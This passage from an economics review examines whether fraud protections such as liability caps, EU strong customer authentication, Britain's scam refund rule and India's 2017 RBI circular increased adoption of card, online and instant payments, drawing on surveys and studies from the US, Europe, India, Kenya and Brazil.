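The 2010 survey asked a single question about "permanent financial loss or unwanted disclosure of personal information", but a payment method can have a high risk of one and a low risk of the other. Cash was called very risky by 37% of respondents and very secure by 25%, perhaps because a thief can keep stolen cash but learns nothing about its owner.

Schuh and Stavins (2015), in *How Do Speed and Security Influence Consumers’ Payment Behavior?*, used new questions in 2013 to separate the risks. Respondents ranked seven features, four about speed and three about security, and protection against financial loss came first. The paper's text gives the share who ranked it most important as 56%, but its table gives 37.4%, which is probably right because the table's column adds up to 100%. Protection of personal information came second, with 20.3%.

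The question about financial loss is the closest these surveys come to measuring a liability cap. It asked people to suppose that someone had stolen or misused a payment method without the owner's permission, and then to rate how well the method protects the owner against permanent financial loss. Because the question assumes the theft has already happened, the answer should depend on how much of the money the owner gets back, which is what a cap changes. A security feature such as a chip makes theft less likely but doesn't change who pays for it. The wording also matches the legal idea of an unauthorised payment and leaves out authorised push payment scams.

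People's answers, however, reflect the protection they believe they have. In *Did the Target Data Breach Change Consumer Assessments of Payment Card Security?* (Greene and Stavins, 2016), about a third of respondents called credit cards risky or very risky on this measure, although the legal cap and the networks' zero-liability policies meant that cardholders could lose almost nothing. For debit cards, which have weaker legal protection, the share was 42%. Some respondents may have been thinking about how often thieves steal card details. Others may not have known about the cap, or may have doubted that the bank would honour it.

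In Schuh and Stavins's model, people who felt better protected against financial loss made a larger share of their payments by debit and credit card. For debit card use, the effect was about as large as that of cost, an exception to the paper's general conclusion that other features matter more. Feeling protected against financial loss had a clear effect on adoption only for credit cards. For adoption of online bill payment, the security of personal information mattered most. Some people who avoided paying bills online were apparently more worried about their data than their money, and a liability cap doesn't protect their data.

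The simulated gains were again small. If everyone's relative rating of a card's financial security rose by 10%, credit cards' share of their holders' payments would rise by 0.22 percentage points from about 26%, and debit cards' share by 0.16 points from about 41%. Americans make about 70 payments a month, so the average credit-card holder would make about two more credit-card payments a year. Schuh and Stavins call this an upper limit because they assumed that everyone would notice the change. The estimate covers only people who already have the card, so it doesn't show how many others would get one.

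The two papers differ on which payment methods security affects, and both differ from an earlier analysis of the 2008 survey, which Stavins summarises. The table lists the methods that people were more likely to have, or used more, when they rated them as more secure.

| Survey | Security and adoption | Security and use |
|---|---|---|
| 2008, single question | online bill payment, payment by account number | cash, cheques, debit cards, prepaid cards |
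| 2010, single question | debit cards, online bill payment, payment by account number | cash, cheques, credit cards |
| 2013, single question | debit cards, online bill payment, payment by account number | cheques, debit cards |
| 2013, financial loss only | credit cards | debit cards, credit cards |

The 2010 finding that fear affects whether people get a debit card, but not how much they use it, doesn't hold in the other years. The link between fear and adopting the two methods of paying straight from a bank account is more reliable, since it appears in all three years. It is no longer statistically significant when the question is about financial loss alone, although it comes close for online bill payment.

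### What people do after a theft or a breach

Ratings only record opinions, so it helps to look at people who have had a reason to be afraid. *Identity Theft and Consumer Payment Choice* (Kahn and Liñares-Zegarra, 2014) used the 2009 survey of 2,173 people. About 5% had been victims of identity theft but didn't know another victim, 21% knew a victim but hadn't been one, and 10% had been victims and knew another. The paper compared each group with everyone else, holding constant their incomes, backgrounds and opinions of each payment method.

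Victims who knew no other victim made about 24 fewer online bill payments and 29 more credit-card payments a year. Victims who did know another made about 46 more credit-card payments a year. Kahn and Liñares-Zegarra suggest that the legal cap on liability and the networks' zero-liability policies may have attracted victims to credit cards. If so, the cap gave frightened customers an alternative to cash but didn't bring new people into electronic payments.

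But people who use credit cards a lot also give thieves more chances to steal their details. Kahn and Liñares-Zegarra reply that people who knew a victim also behaved differently, which their own card use can't easily explain. This argument is stronger for online bill payment, which people used less even if only a friend had been a victim, than for credit cards, where the same group showed no clear rise in overall use. Victims who knew another victim were also more likely than average to have online bill payment, at about 55% against 49%, which is hard to explain by fear. When Schuh and Stavins applied the same method to the 2013 survey, the only clear effect that remained was that direct victims made fewer payments by account number.

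A data breach is a cleaner test, because customers don't cause it. On 19 December 2013 the American retailer Target announced that hackers might have accessed 40 million card accounts. The Boston Fed was running an extra survey on security at the time, which 1,808 people answered before the news and 100 answered after it. Of those who answered before, 37% rated debit cards secure or very secure for personal information, compared with 23% of those who answered after. The later group was younger and more likely to have jobs, but its relative rating of debit cards was still 11.3% lower after Greene and Stavins adjusted for such differences. The two groups had given debit cards similar ratings for overall security before the breach, which makes the news a likely cause.

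Ratings for protection against financial loss did not change. People may have expected their bank to refund them, or the news may have made them think about stolen data. Either way, the breach seems to have damaged a kind of trust that a liability cap doesn't protect.

People didn't stop using their debit cards. The cards accounted for 31.1% of consumers' monthly payments in autumn 2013 and 30.8% a year later, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But Schuh and Stavins's model would have predicted a fall of only about 0.02 percentage points from an 11.3% drop in that rating, too small a change for a survey to detect. The figures rule out a large move away from debit cards, though a few people may have given them up. Greene and Stavins cite Dutch research that found newspaper reports of card fraud reduced debit card use for a single day.

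Stavins's simulation assumed that almost everyone's security rating would move by a whole point, a much larger change than the survey found after the breach. Among people who answered in both years, the average security rating of debit cards fell from 3.14 to 3.02. Even if the breach caused all of that fall, one of the most publicised thefts of card data lowered the average by only 0.12 points.

Trust may also spread from person to person. Kahn, Liñares-Zegarra and Stavins used surveys from 2008 to 2014 in *Are There Social Spillovers in Consumers’ Security Assessments of Payment Instruments?* and found that other people's views of a payment method's security influence one's own. Stavins's 2017 review reports that this influence had only a small effect on how people paid.

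### Fear and avoidance in Europe

European researchers have found clearer signs that fear keeps people from using online services. In *Measuring the Influence of Perceived Cybercrime Risk on Online Service Avoidance*, Riek, Böhme and Moore (2015) analysed a 2012 European Commission survey of the 27 countries then in the EU, using a structural equation model, which estimates several linked relationships at once. People who had experienced cybercrime saw more risk online, and people who saw more risk were more inclined to avoid online banking, online shopping and social networks. People who felt confident online saw less risk and were more likely to bank and shop there.

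The link between perceived risk and avoiding online services seems to last. Riek, Abramova and Böhme (2017), in *Analyzing Persistent Impact of Cybercrime on the Societal Level*, repeated the analysis for 2012, 2013 and 2014 and found that people who perceived more risk were more likely to avoid online banking and shopping each year. Yet between 2012 and 2014, more internet users took up both services while concern about cybercrime grew in 19 of the 27 countries. Both findings can be true, because the more fearful people may hold back in any one year while better services and habit draw in fearful and confident people alike over time.

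Another explanation, from Riek and his co-authors, is that people also avoid websites they don't know. Someone may keep buying from a familiar shop but refuse to try a new one, so fear affects where they shop online more than whether they do. If this is common, a legal guarantee might help unknown sellers more than it increases the total number of online shoppers.

These results are harder to quantify than the American ones because the European researchers measured whether people intended to avoid a service, while the Boston economists recorded which payment methods people had and how often they used them. People who intend to avoid online banking don't always do so for long, especially if their local branch closes.

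### Do surveys exaggerate fear or miss it?

People who say fear keeps them from paying or banking online may just not be interested. Stavins cites a 2013 Federal Reserve survey in which phone owners who didn't make mobile payments gave security as their main reason, but that is an easy answer for someone who has never needed to pay by phone. Research on what people do mostly supports this doubt about stated reasons. Fear predicts behavior less well than people's stated priorities suggest, and after the Target breach people trusted debit cards less but kept using them.

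Surveys can miss the people whom fear affects most, those who never consider adopting at all. The 2012 European survey interviewed 26,593 people, of whom about 18,000 used the internet, according to Moore's *How Do Consumers React to Cybercrime?* The analysis of avoidance covered only internet users, so it can't count anyone who stayed offline for fear of fraud. The Boston survey includes people without debit cards or online bill payment, but they may never have thought about the things they are asked to rate.

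Stavins's relative ratings also understate a general distrust of electronic payments. Suppose one person rates debit cards 1 for security and the other six payment methods 5. Their relative rating for debit cards is ln(1/5), or −1.61. A second person rates cash and cheques 5 and all five electronic methods 1. Their relative rating for debit cards is only −0.54, because they rate four of the six alternatives just as low. The second person has at least as much reason to avoid debit cards, but their distrust of the cards counts only a third as much in the model. These may be the people a general promise of protection would reassure, and the simulation would underestimate its effect on them.

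It is hard to say how many people avoided electronic payments entirely. In the United States in 2010 there can't have been very many, since 78% of adults had a debit card and 70% had a credit card. The group could be much larger for a newer technology that most people haven't tried.

A bigger limitation is that the Americans in these surveys already had legal caps on their losses. Their answers show how much fear remained with those caps in place, and the simulations estimate the effect of reassuring people further. In a country with no protection, a first cap might lead more people to pay and bank online than these estimates suggest, or very few if most people never heard of it.

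## Did newer fraud rules increase online shopping and instant payments?

Regulators have collected detailed records of what followed two recent fraud rules, Europe's requirement for two-factor checks (strong customer authentication) and Britain's requirement to refund scam victims. Fraud probably fell after both, but there is no good evidence that either rule led people to shop online or send instant payments more often. The two-factor checks may have reduced online card spending.

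### How a two-factor checkout works

The EU's revised Payment Services Directive introduced strong customer authentication, which took effect in September 2019. The payer must supply two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), or something they are (such as a fingerprint). For an online payment, the check must also produce a code that works only for that amount and payee, so a thief who steals the code can't use it for a different payment.

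For cards, the usual method is 3D Secure, the system that Visa first offered as Verified by Visa. Ardizzi (2017), in *Innovation in Customer Authentication Methods, Card-Based Internet Payments and User Experience*, sets out the steps:

1. The shopper enters their card details, and the shop's server contacts the bank that issued the card.
2. The bank confirms that it has enrolled the card for the check.
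3. A window opens in which the shopper types a password or a one-time code, which may come from a text message, an app or a small device.
4. The bank verifies the answer and lets the shop know, through the shop's own payment firm.
5. The shop sends a payment request with digital proof of the check, and the bank approves the payment.

Without 3D Secure, the shopper enters the card details and the bank approves or refuses the payment. 3D Secure adds steps that give an honest shopper several new ways to fail, such as forgetting a password or leaving their phone in another room. In return, the cost of a fraudulent purchase moves from the shop to the bank that issued the card. Despite that incentive, shops adopted 3D Secure much more slowly than its backers had expected.

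The European rule lets payment firms skip the check for some payments, including small ones, regular ones to the same payee, those to payees the customer has marked as trusted, and those the firm's own analysis rates as low-risk.

### Did the checks reduce fraud?

*The security of retail payment instruments* (Cologgi, 2023) uses reports that more than 500 Italian payment firms filed every six months from late 2019 to late 2021. Many firms were slow to comply, and most online card payments went through without the check until the end of 2020. The share of remote payments (mostly online purchases) that included the check, measured by value, rose from 11% in late 2019 to 47% in late 2021. Over the same period, fraud fell from 0.179% to 0.105% of the value of remote payments. These figures cover cards and electronic money, such as prepaid balances.

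Cologgi estimates that the check cuts the risk of fraud on remote card payments by about 60%. His model compares each firm with itself over time and controls for changes that affected every firm at once, such as the pandemic. A 1% rise in a firm's authenticated domestic payments came with a rise of about 0.13% in its total fraud, compared with about 0.31% for a 1% rise in its unauthenticated payments. The first figure is 58% lower, which the paper rounds to 60%. The same method gives a reduction of about 80% for electronic money.

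This comparison has a weakness, because 1% of a small category is less money than 1% of a large one. Over the whole period, authenticated payments made up 27% of the value of remote payments and unauthenticated ones 73%. If the check had no effect, so that both kinds of payment were equally risky, 1% growth in authenticated payments would raise total fraud by 0.27%, while 1% growth in unauthenticated payments would raise it by 0.73%. The first figure is 63% lower than the second, so the method could produce a "reduction" of around 60% from the difference in size alone. Firms differ in their mix of payments, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but the 60% is not a reliable measure of how much safer the check makes a payment.

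The evidence is stronger that the check reduced fraud by some amount. The overall fraud rate on remote payments fell by 41%. It would have fallen by 40% if the check had stopped all fraud on the payments it covered and nothing else had changed. Since the check doesn't stop all fraud, either firms applied it first to their riskiest payments or something else also helped.

Figures for the whole European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) point the same way. In 2024, card payments without the check had twice the fraud rate of those with it, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025). The rate was three times as high without the check when the shop's payment firm was outside the area, where the law may not require it.

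However, these comparisons can mislead because firms choose which payments to check. Bank transfers made with the check had higher fraud rates than those made without it, which the EBA and ECB attribute to firms using the check on larger and riskier transfers. The exemptions are also hard to judge. Cologgi found that exempted payments were no riskier than checked ones. The EBA and ECB found that most kinds of remote card payment made without the check had more fraud than card payments overall, but the overall figure includes purchases in shops, where fraud is rarer.

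### Did the checks put shoppers off?

Ardizzi's study is about the shoppers who might give up at step three. It uses half-yearly data on 58 Italian card issuers from 2011 to 2016, before the European requirement took effect. Regulators were already encouraging stronger checks, but shops could usually choose whether to use 3D Secure. Ardizzi tested whether an issuer's online spending per credit card fell when the share of its online purchases that went through 3D Secure rose, controlling for lasting differences between issuers and changes common to all issuers.

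Spending fell relative to what the model would otherwise predict. The coefficient on the logarithm of spending is about −0.34, so each additional percentage point of checked purchases went with about 0.34% less online spending per card. Suppose an issuer's customers each spend €200 online in six months and the share of checked purchases rises from 20% to 60%. The model predicts that their spending will fall to about €175. For a change from no checks to a check on every purchase, it predicts a 29% fall, with a margin of error from about 12% to 42%.

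Ardizzi also tested a measure closer to adoption, the share of credit cards that customers used online at least once in the six months. That share was about 0.1 percentage points lower for each additional percentage point of checked purchases. Taken literally, checking every purchase instead of none would lower the share by almost 10 percentage points, when the average was only 12%. A password window seems unlikely to drive away so many online shoppers, so something else probably explains part of the result.

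A change in where people shop could explain this link. For example, an issuer's customers might spend €100 at shops that use 3D Secure and €100 at shops that don't. If they halve their spending at the second group for some unrelated reason, total spending falls by a quarter and the checked share rises from a half to two-thirds. The data would then link more checks to less spending, even though the checks hadn't put anyone off. Ardizzi tried to guard against problems like this by using past values of the variables to predict current ones, and the estimates stayed between −0.34 and −0.46. That helps but doesn't rule out the problem, because shopping habits can shift gradually over several years.

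Even if the effect on credit cards is real, shops may have lost less than the fall in credit card spending suggests. Italians also shop online with prepaid cards, which mostly did not use 3D Secure until after 2014. At issuers where checks on credit cards spread, online spending per prepaid card rose, although this result held only in Ardizzi's simpler models. Some shoppers had apparently switched to prepaid cards to avoid the checks. Prepaid cards were a common alternative, as credit cards accounted for only about 41% of online purchases. Online payments by credit and prepaid card together grew by about 20% a year throughout the period, so the checks can at most have slowed the growth of online shopping.

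Industry estimates are larger. PayPal estimated that shoppers abandoned an additional 40% of transactions after 3D Secure was introduced. Ardizzi points out that outsiders cannot assess such companies' methods and that the figures reflect the companies' own point of view. Cologgi cites an Italian bank's calculation that 22% of online purchases in the first half of 2021 failed because of problems with the new authentication, though many of those shoppers presumably tried again. Cologgi also cites French evidence that the problems may be limited to the first months, while customers get used to the new methods. Shoppers in Ardizzi's data may have been encountering the check for the first time, in which case his estimate would exaggerate its lasting effect.

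The check's benefit is small enough that losing even a modest number of customers matters. Cologgi estimates that it saved about €25 million a year in fraud on Italian cards and electronic money, or roughly 4 cents for every €100 that people spent remotely. That estimate counts the whole fall in the fraud rate as an effect of the check. If a shop makes €5 profit on a €100 purchase, losing one purchase in 120 cancels the saving. When shoppers buy the same thing elsewhere, the loss to the economy is smaller, but the shop's loss is the same. Cologgi leaves abandoned purchases and any long-run gain from greater trust to future research.

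### Security steps before the first payment

Checks can also discourage people before they have made any payment. Lambrecht, Seim and Tucker (2010), in *Stuck in the Adoption Funnel*, studied a large German retail bank between September 2001 and July 2003. To bank online, customers handed in a paper form at a branch. The bank then posted them a login ID and, separately, a list of six-digit numbers. These worked much like today's one-time codes, with each online transaction using up one number.

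The bank had designed this security process under pressure from European regulators, who required each customer's consent before the bank put their data online. That requirement came from the EU's 1995 data-protection directive. Many customers didn't complete the process. In an earlier version of the paper, Lambrecht and colleagues reported that 73% of those who signed up ever logged in, 63% ever made an online transaction, and only 24% ever made more transactions online than offline.

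Some people who drop out were never very interested, so the researchers needed delays unrelated to customers' interest. They used school vacations and public holidays, which fall on different dates in Germany's 16 states. Someone who signs up just before a school vacation may be away when the letters arrive, so two equally interested customers could face different delays because they lived in different states or signed up in different weeks. The bank's marketing was national, so local advertising is unlikely to explain the difference.

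The final analysis covers 2,130 customers who made at least one online transaction. Lambrecht and colleagues counted a customer as interrupted if they didn't log in during the month they signed up, or didn't make a transaction in the month they first logged in. An interruption before the first login cut the chance of another online transaction in the following month by 16 percentage points, but the effect nearly vanished after about three months. An interruption between the first login and the first transaction cut it by 28 points, and the effect was still about 15 points after nine months. Without interruptions, the share of customers who made a transaction in the month after their first would have been 64% instead of 49%.

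The researchers' explanation is that people lose the login letter or the list of numbers, or forget how the website works, and relearning it takes effort. If this is right, security steps do more harm when they spread setup over several weeks than when they add a minute to each payment. A code sent to a phone arrives in seconds, so a shopper has little time to forget anything, but a new banking app that requires an activation letter would have the same problem as the German bank.

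The study measures the harm from delays that the security steps made possible. It doesn't measure the effect of the steps, because every customer had to go through them. A bank that let people in with only a password might have had more active customers, or it might have had more fraud, which scared some customers away. The main analysis also excludes people who never made a transaction, so the estimates describe later use better than adoption.

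### Who pays when the customer sends the money

A one-time code does little against an authorised push payment scam, because the person who enters the code is the real account holder. The EBA and ECB report that manipulation of the payer accounted for more than half the value of fraudulent bank transfers in 2024. Customers bore about 85% of the losses on transfers, compared with 38% on card payments. Total payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose by 17% in 2024 to €4.2 billion, but stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments. In a press release, the EBA (2025) concluded that strong authentication still works against the types of fraud it was designed for, but that new measures are needed against the manipulation of payers.

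One such measure is Britain's refund rule, which has covered Faster Payments, the system for near-instant bank transfers, since 7 October 2024. The Bank of England introduced similar requirements for CHAPS, which handles large same-day transfers. The victim's bank must normally pay the refund within five business days, then recover half of it from the firm that received the payment. It may deduct up to £100 from each claim. The table shows how this deduction works with the £85,000 limit.

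| What happened | Victim gets back | Victim's bank pays | Receiving firm pays | Victim loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2,000 to a fake landlord, bank keeps back £100 | £1,900 | £950 | £950 | £100 |
| £100,000 to a fake investment firm, bank keeps back nothing | £85,000 | £42,500 | £42,500 | £15,000 |
| £2,000 to a fraudster's account abroad | no refund required | £0 | £0 | £2,000 |

The rule also doesn't cover payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most transfers between a person's own accounts, payments for unlawful purposes, or ordinary disputes about goods that arrive late or broken. A bank can refuse a refund if the customer didn't take enough care. Customers must pay attention to relevant warnings, report the scam promptly, answer the bank's questions and agree to a police report where the bank requires one. A bank can't apply this test, or keep back the £100, if the customer was vulnerable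 in a way that made it much harder to resist the scam. Victims must also notify their bank within 13 months.

The £85,000 limit affects few people. Frontier Economics calculates that it covers more than 99% of eligible claims and more than 95% of their value. The exceptions and how firms apply them matter more. Refund rates ranged from 21% of scam losses at one firm to 94% at another, although part of that gap comes from differences in how firms record scams.

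The rule changed the most for the firms that receive stolen money. Many large banks already refunded their own customers under an earlier voluntary code. In 2023, members of the code refunded 68% of losses, and firms outside it refunded 17%, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee. But the firms whose accounts criminals used to collect the money generally paid nothing. The rule gave them a direct financial reason to find and close those accounts.

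### What the refund rule changed

The evaluation described in the first section found that scam losses fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The number of scams fell less, from about 23,300 a month to 20,400. Individual scam payments became more frequent again in spring and summer 2025, mostly for small amounts.

Consumers are about £73 million a year better off. Of this, £39 million comes from higher refund rates and £34 million from avoided scams that firms would not have refunded. The total equals the fall in scam losses only by coincidence. Firms paid about the same amount in refunds as before, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller total. Their new costs were £44 million to £56 million a year for preventing scams, handling claims and reporting.

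Subtracting those costs from the £73 million fall in scams gives a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year. The benefit would be £18 million higher if scams that take more than six months to come to light fell at the same rate as the others. But losses to international scams, which the rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million a year between 2023 and 2025. If the rule caused all of that rise by pushing criminals towards payments abroad, the net result, including the extra £18 million, would be between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics thinks a gain is more likely, because scams would probably have increased without the rule.

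Two other changes happened at about the same time, so the rule may not explain the whole fall. Banks extended a service that checks whether the payee's name matches the account, and by 2024 it covered around 99% of Faster Payments transactions. From 30 October 2024, a new law gave banks more time to hold suspicious payments. Still, firms told the evaluators that the refund rule was an important reason they invested in preventing scams, so it probably explains some of the fall.

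### Did more people use instant payments?

One of the regulator's four aims for its scam policies was to increase confidence in Faster Payments. The evaluators didn't measure confidence directly, but they expected any effect to be limited so far because only 24% of consumers knew about the rule.

Low awareness limits how much the rule can increase the use of instant transfers. Suppose that 5% of adults avoid these transfers because they fear scams, and that everyone in this group who hears about the rule starts sending them. If awareness in the group is also 24%, about 1.2% of adults would start. The American surveys on fear of fraud suggest that far from everyone who heard about the rule would change their behaviour.

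The fall in scams is also too small for most people to notice from their own experience or their friends'. Britain has roughly 55 million adults, so the 23,300 scams a month before the rule came to about one a year for every 200 adults. After the rule, there was about one for every 225.

In the first year of the rule, the number of Faster Payments rose by 12% and their total value by 8%, according to Pay.UK, which operates the system. Frontier Economics cites these figures in the technical report behind the evaluation but doesn't compare them with growth in earlier years, so we can't tell whether the rule made any difference. Growth alone is weak evidence that the rule increased use, because instant payments also grew quickly in India and Brazil under different rules.

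The totals don't distinguish new users from existing ones either. The number of payments grew faster than their value, so the average payment shrank by about 4%. People may have started using instant transfers for smaller everyday purchases, or businesses may have split up their payments. Either change would increase the number of payments without adding new users.

The refund rule may have restored trust among victims. One consumer group told the evaluators that 71% of the victims it had helped trusted their bank more because of the scheme. Because they had help with their claims, they may have had a better experience than most. The same group reported that very poor treatment led others to lose trust in their banks. Even a full refund doesn't undo the emotional harm. In the regulator's survey, 49% of scam victims trusted other people less afterwards. A refund may keep some victims using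 bank transfers, but they were already users before the scam.

There are also signs of added friction. One firm told the evaluators that it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Firms gave no comparable data on how many genuine payments they had delayed, so the total harm can't be calculated. The strongest complaints come from open banking, where a shopper pays a merchant directly from a bank account through another company's app. One company described payments that took between six and 16 screens. It also reported that the share of customers who completed a payment fell by around 10 percentage points after one bank began asking first-time users for a card-reader code. This is a rare before-and-after comparison, but the company has an interest in fewer checks. Open banking continued to grow overall, and the evaluators found no clear sign that the refund rule had slowed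 it much.

### Why less fraud may not lead to more use

Fraud figures alone can't show whether a rule has made a technology more attractive, because a bank could eliminate payment fraud by refusing every payment. Researchers also need to know how many honest payments went through and how many people made one for the first time.

The two rules differ in who bears the burden and who benefits. Strong customer authentication adds a step for everyone who has to pass the check, though most of them would never have been victims of fraud. Much of the saving from preventing card fraud goes to banks and shops, because customers often already had a right to a refund. Customers will shop more only if they were worried about fraud and believe that the check protects them.

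The British rule requires less of most customers. Someone whose payments look normal may never see a new warning or have a payment held, and they gain a right to a refund if a fraudster tricks them. This makes the rule more likely to increase adoption, provided that people know about the refund. But millions of people already used the payment system every day when the rule was introduced, so there may have been few adults left to start using it.

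Better tests are possible for both rules. European countries and banks completed their switch to strong authentication at different times, so researchers could compare how many people shopped online for the first time before and after each switch. For the refund rule, a bank could take its customers who have never sent an instant transfer and tell a random half of them that it would have to refund them if they were scammed. If those customers were no more likely than the rest to send an instant transfer over the next six months, a lack of protection was probably not what had stopped them.

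## Did digital payments spread where legal protection was thin or came late?

In India, Kenya and Brazil, millions of people took up a new way to pay before detailed fraud rules arrived, much as Britons had taken to cash machines. Fast adoption therefore doesn't require strong fraud protection. It is harder to tell from these cases whether such protection speeds adoption up, because all three countries already had some consumer law and other things were changing at the same time. The best evidence on distrust comes from an experiment in Ghana. Nearly everyone in the study area already used mobile money, but they used it much more once agents stopped overcharging them.

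### India's 2017 rule and the growth of UPI

India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI), launched in April 2016, lets people send money instantly between bank accounts by phone. The Reserve Bank of India's *Customer Protection* circular of 6 July 2017 limited what customers could lose to unauthorised electronic payments. It was openly a consumer trust rule, requiring banks to design systems that make customers "feel safe". The Reserve Bank also cited a recent surge in complaints as a reason for the rule, so the growth of electronic payments helped prompt it.

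Under the circular, a bank at fault bears the whole loss, even if the customer never reports it. A customer who is careless, for example by sharing a password, bears all losses up to the time they report them. When the fault lies elsewhere in the payment system, the customer's share depends on how quickly they report the loss. They pay nothing if they report it within three working days of the bank's alert. If they take four to seven, they pay at most ₹5,000, ₹10,000 or ₹25,000 per payment, depending on the type of account (₹10,000 was then worth about $150). After that, the bank's policy determines their share. The bank has to prove that the customer is liable.

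The Reserve Bank of India published a draft revision in March 2026 and finalised it in June, with effect from 1 January 2027 (*RBI Issues Amendment Directions*, 2026). The table compares the two versions for a customer who loses ₹40,000 from an ordinary savings account in a single payment.

| What happened | Customer loses under the 2017 circular | Customer loses from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
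| The bank's security failed | ₹0 | ₹0 |
| A payment app's security failed, and the customer reports the next day | ₹0 | ₹0 |
| The same, but the customer reports six working days after the alert | ₹10,000 | depends on the bank's policy |
| The customer gave a caller a one-time code and reports the next day | ₹40,000 | ₹15,000 |

The last row reflects a new compensation scheme for losses of up to ₹50,000. It pays 85% of the loss or ₹25,000, whichever is lower, and the central bank bears most of the cost. Victims can claim only once in their lives and only for frauds in the scheme's first year, and they must also report the fraud to the national cybercrime service within five days. These limits should keep moral hazard small.

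*RBI Tightens Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Electronic Banking Transactions* (Economic Laws Practice, 2026), an Indian law firm's summary, presents the revision as stronger protection. It mostly is, but the third row shows an exception. The Reserve Bank of India (2026) text for local area banks drops the capped middle tier, so anyone who reports after five calendar days depends on the bank's policy. The revision also covers payments that customers approve under coercion, such as when a fraudster posing as a police officer threatens arrest, but someone who willingly pays a fake online shop seems to remain unprotected.

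UPI's growth makes the 2017 circular look like a success. The monthly counts below come from the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs UPI, as reported by DataReign, Inc42's *Govt-Backed UPI Ends 2018 With A Record 620 Mn Transactions In December*, and World Trade Scanner's *India Celebrates 10 Years of UPI*.

| Month | UPI payments |
|---|---|
| A month in 2016 | 0.1 million |
| September 2017 | 30.8 million |
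| October 2017 | 76.8 million |
| December 2018 | 620 million |
| March 2026 | 22.6 billion |

People made about 70 million UPI payments before September 2017 and about 108 million in September and October, just after the circular.

But the circular covered every kind of electronic banking, and other kinds grew at very different rates. According to the Reserve Bank of India's annual counts, payments through IMPS, an older instant-transfer service, doubled to about 1 billion in the year to March 2018. Payments through NEFT, the standard bank-transfer service, rose by only 20%. The same rule protected both, so something else must explain the difference.

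The size of the new payments also suggests that the circular did not cause the increase. Between September and October 2017, the number of UPI payments rose by 149% but their total value rose by only 33%. The additional payments averaged about ₹380, compared with about ₹1,720 for payments in September. People who had been waiting for protection would presumably care most about it for large payments. The many small payments look more like a response to Google's UPI app, Tez, which launched in mid-September and gave users small cash rewards. This evidence is weak, however, because cautious newcomers might also start with small amounts.

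The other popular explanation is the government's sudden withdrawal of ₹500 and ₹1,000 notes in November 2016. According to OpenGov Asia, India's monthly digital payments rose from 736 million in October 2016 to 2 billion in November 2018. UPI accounted for about two-fifths of that increase. The cash shortage may have led shops and customers to try paying by phone, but UPI's big jump came ten months after the withdrawal, when new notes were circulating again.

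Low prices probably mattered more over the long run. UPI payments were generally free for the sender, and mobile data became much cheaper after the operator Reliance Jio entered the market in September 2016. Both would support years of growth, though neither explains a jump in a single month. Researchers could measure the effects of the cash shortage and of cheap data by comparing districts, because new notes and fast mobile networks reached some places before others. They can't measure the circular's effect this way because it applied everywhere at once.

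The circular also protected customers less in practice than on paper. Economic Laws Practice describes a 2026 case in which an HDFC Bank customer lost about ₹3.8 million after criminals took over his phone number. The circular had put the burden of proof on banks almost nine years earlier, but he still needed the Bombay High Court to enforce it. The court ordered the bank to repay him and rejected its argument that the use of a one-time code was enough to prove negligence. British banks had made much the same argument about PINs.

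### Kenya and Brazil

Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile operator, launched M-PESA in March 2007. Customers hand cash to an agent, often a shopkeeper, who credits their phone account, and they can then send the money by text message. M-PESA had about 2 million customers after one year and more than 9 million after three, in a country of about 40 million people. Kenya passed its payments law only in 2011, so the law can't have caused the early growth.

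For many Kenyans, the alternative to M-PESA was to travel with cash or ask someone else to carry it, so a service with no guarantee against fraud could still be the safest way to send money home. Fear of fraud limits adoption only if the new technology seems riskier than the old one.

Brazil's central bank launched Pix, its instant-payment system, on 16 November 2020 and required the largest banks to offer it. Brazilians made roughly 9 billion Pix payments in 2021, 24 billion in 2022 and more than 60 billion in 2024. The fraud-refund mechanism started on 16 November 2021 (Mercado&Consumo, *Pix terá mecanismo especial de devolução de dinheiro*, 2021), so most of the 2021 payments came before it.

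Until then, only the person who had received a payment could start a refund, so a victim needed the fraudster's cooperation. Banco Central do Brasil's *Voto 119/2021–BCB* (2021) sets out the new procedure:

1. The victim's bank notifies the bank that received the money.
2. The receiving bank immediately freezes the disputed amount, or whatever is left of it.
3. If the receiving bank agrees that there was fraud, it sends back what it has frozen.

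This gives victims much less than the British refund rule does. The receiving bank has to cover a loss itself only if it rejects a notice without good reason or never got its customer's consent to such refunds. Otherwise the victim recovers only what the fraudster has left in the account, and criminals move money on within moments. In September 2022 the mechanism recovered about 5% of the money lost to fraud (Banco Central do Brasil, 2022). Banco Central do Brasil's *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025) puts the average for 2025 at 9.3% of the disputed value and calls the mechanism's effectiveness limited. A new version traces money beyond the first account. In the central bank's example, a fraudster steals 1,000 and empties the first account, and the banks recover the full amount from three later accounts in the chain, whereas the old version would have recovered nothing.

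Few Brazilians seem to have known about the mechanism. *Pix MED 2.0*, a blog post by the payment company PagBrasil, cites a 2024 report in which 68% of Pix scam victims had never heard of it and only 5% knew how to use it. A weak protection that most victims had never heard of probably didn't draw many people to Pix.

Victims had other options. Nunes reported in a Brazilian newspaper that the central bank advised that the victim's bank should assess each fraud and any compensation, as with other banking fraud, and that customers could go to a consumer agency or the courts. The recovery rates therefore leave out money that banks repaid in other ways.

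### Regulation and mobile banking in 35 countries

Kenya's early law was more extensive than the date of its payments act suggests. Gutierrez and Singh (2013), in *What Regulatory Frameworks Are More Conducive to Mobile Banking?*, scored the laws of 35 countries as of the end of 2010, giving up to one point for each of six features. The consumer-protection point had three parts: clear disclosure of account terms, a limit on customers' liability for unauthorised payments, and a simple way to settle disputes.

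Kenya scored 5.17, the joint second-highest total. Based on how the points are divided, it must have met two of the three consumer-protection conditions. India and Brazil must have met all three, as only four countries did. General banking or consumer law could earn these points, and many customers may never have heard of those laws. Still, UPI and Pix grew after some legal protection was in place, and the detailed rules that came later added to that protection.

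Indonesia had the same score as Kenya but far fewer mobile-banking users. To see whether the law made a difference on average, Gutierrez and Singh combined the scores with a 2011 survey of about 37,000 people. They estimated how much more likely a person was to use mobile banking where the law had each feature, adjusting for the person's income, education, age, sex and access to a bank, and for national differences such as income and population. An asterisk marks statistically significant results at the 5% level.

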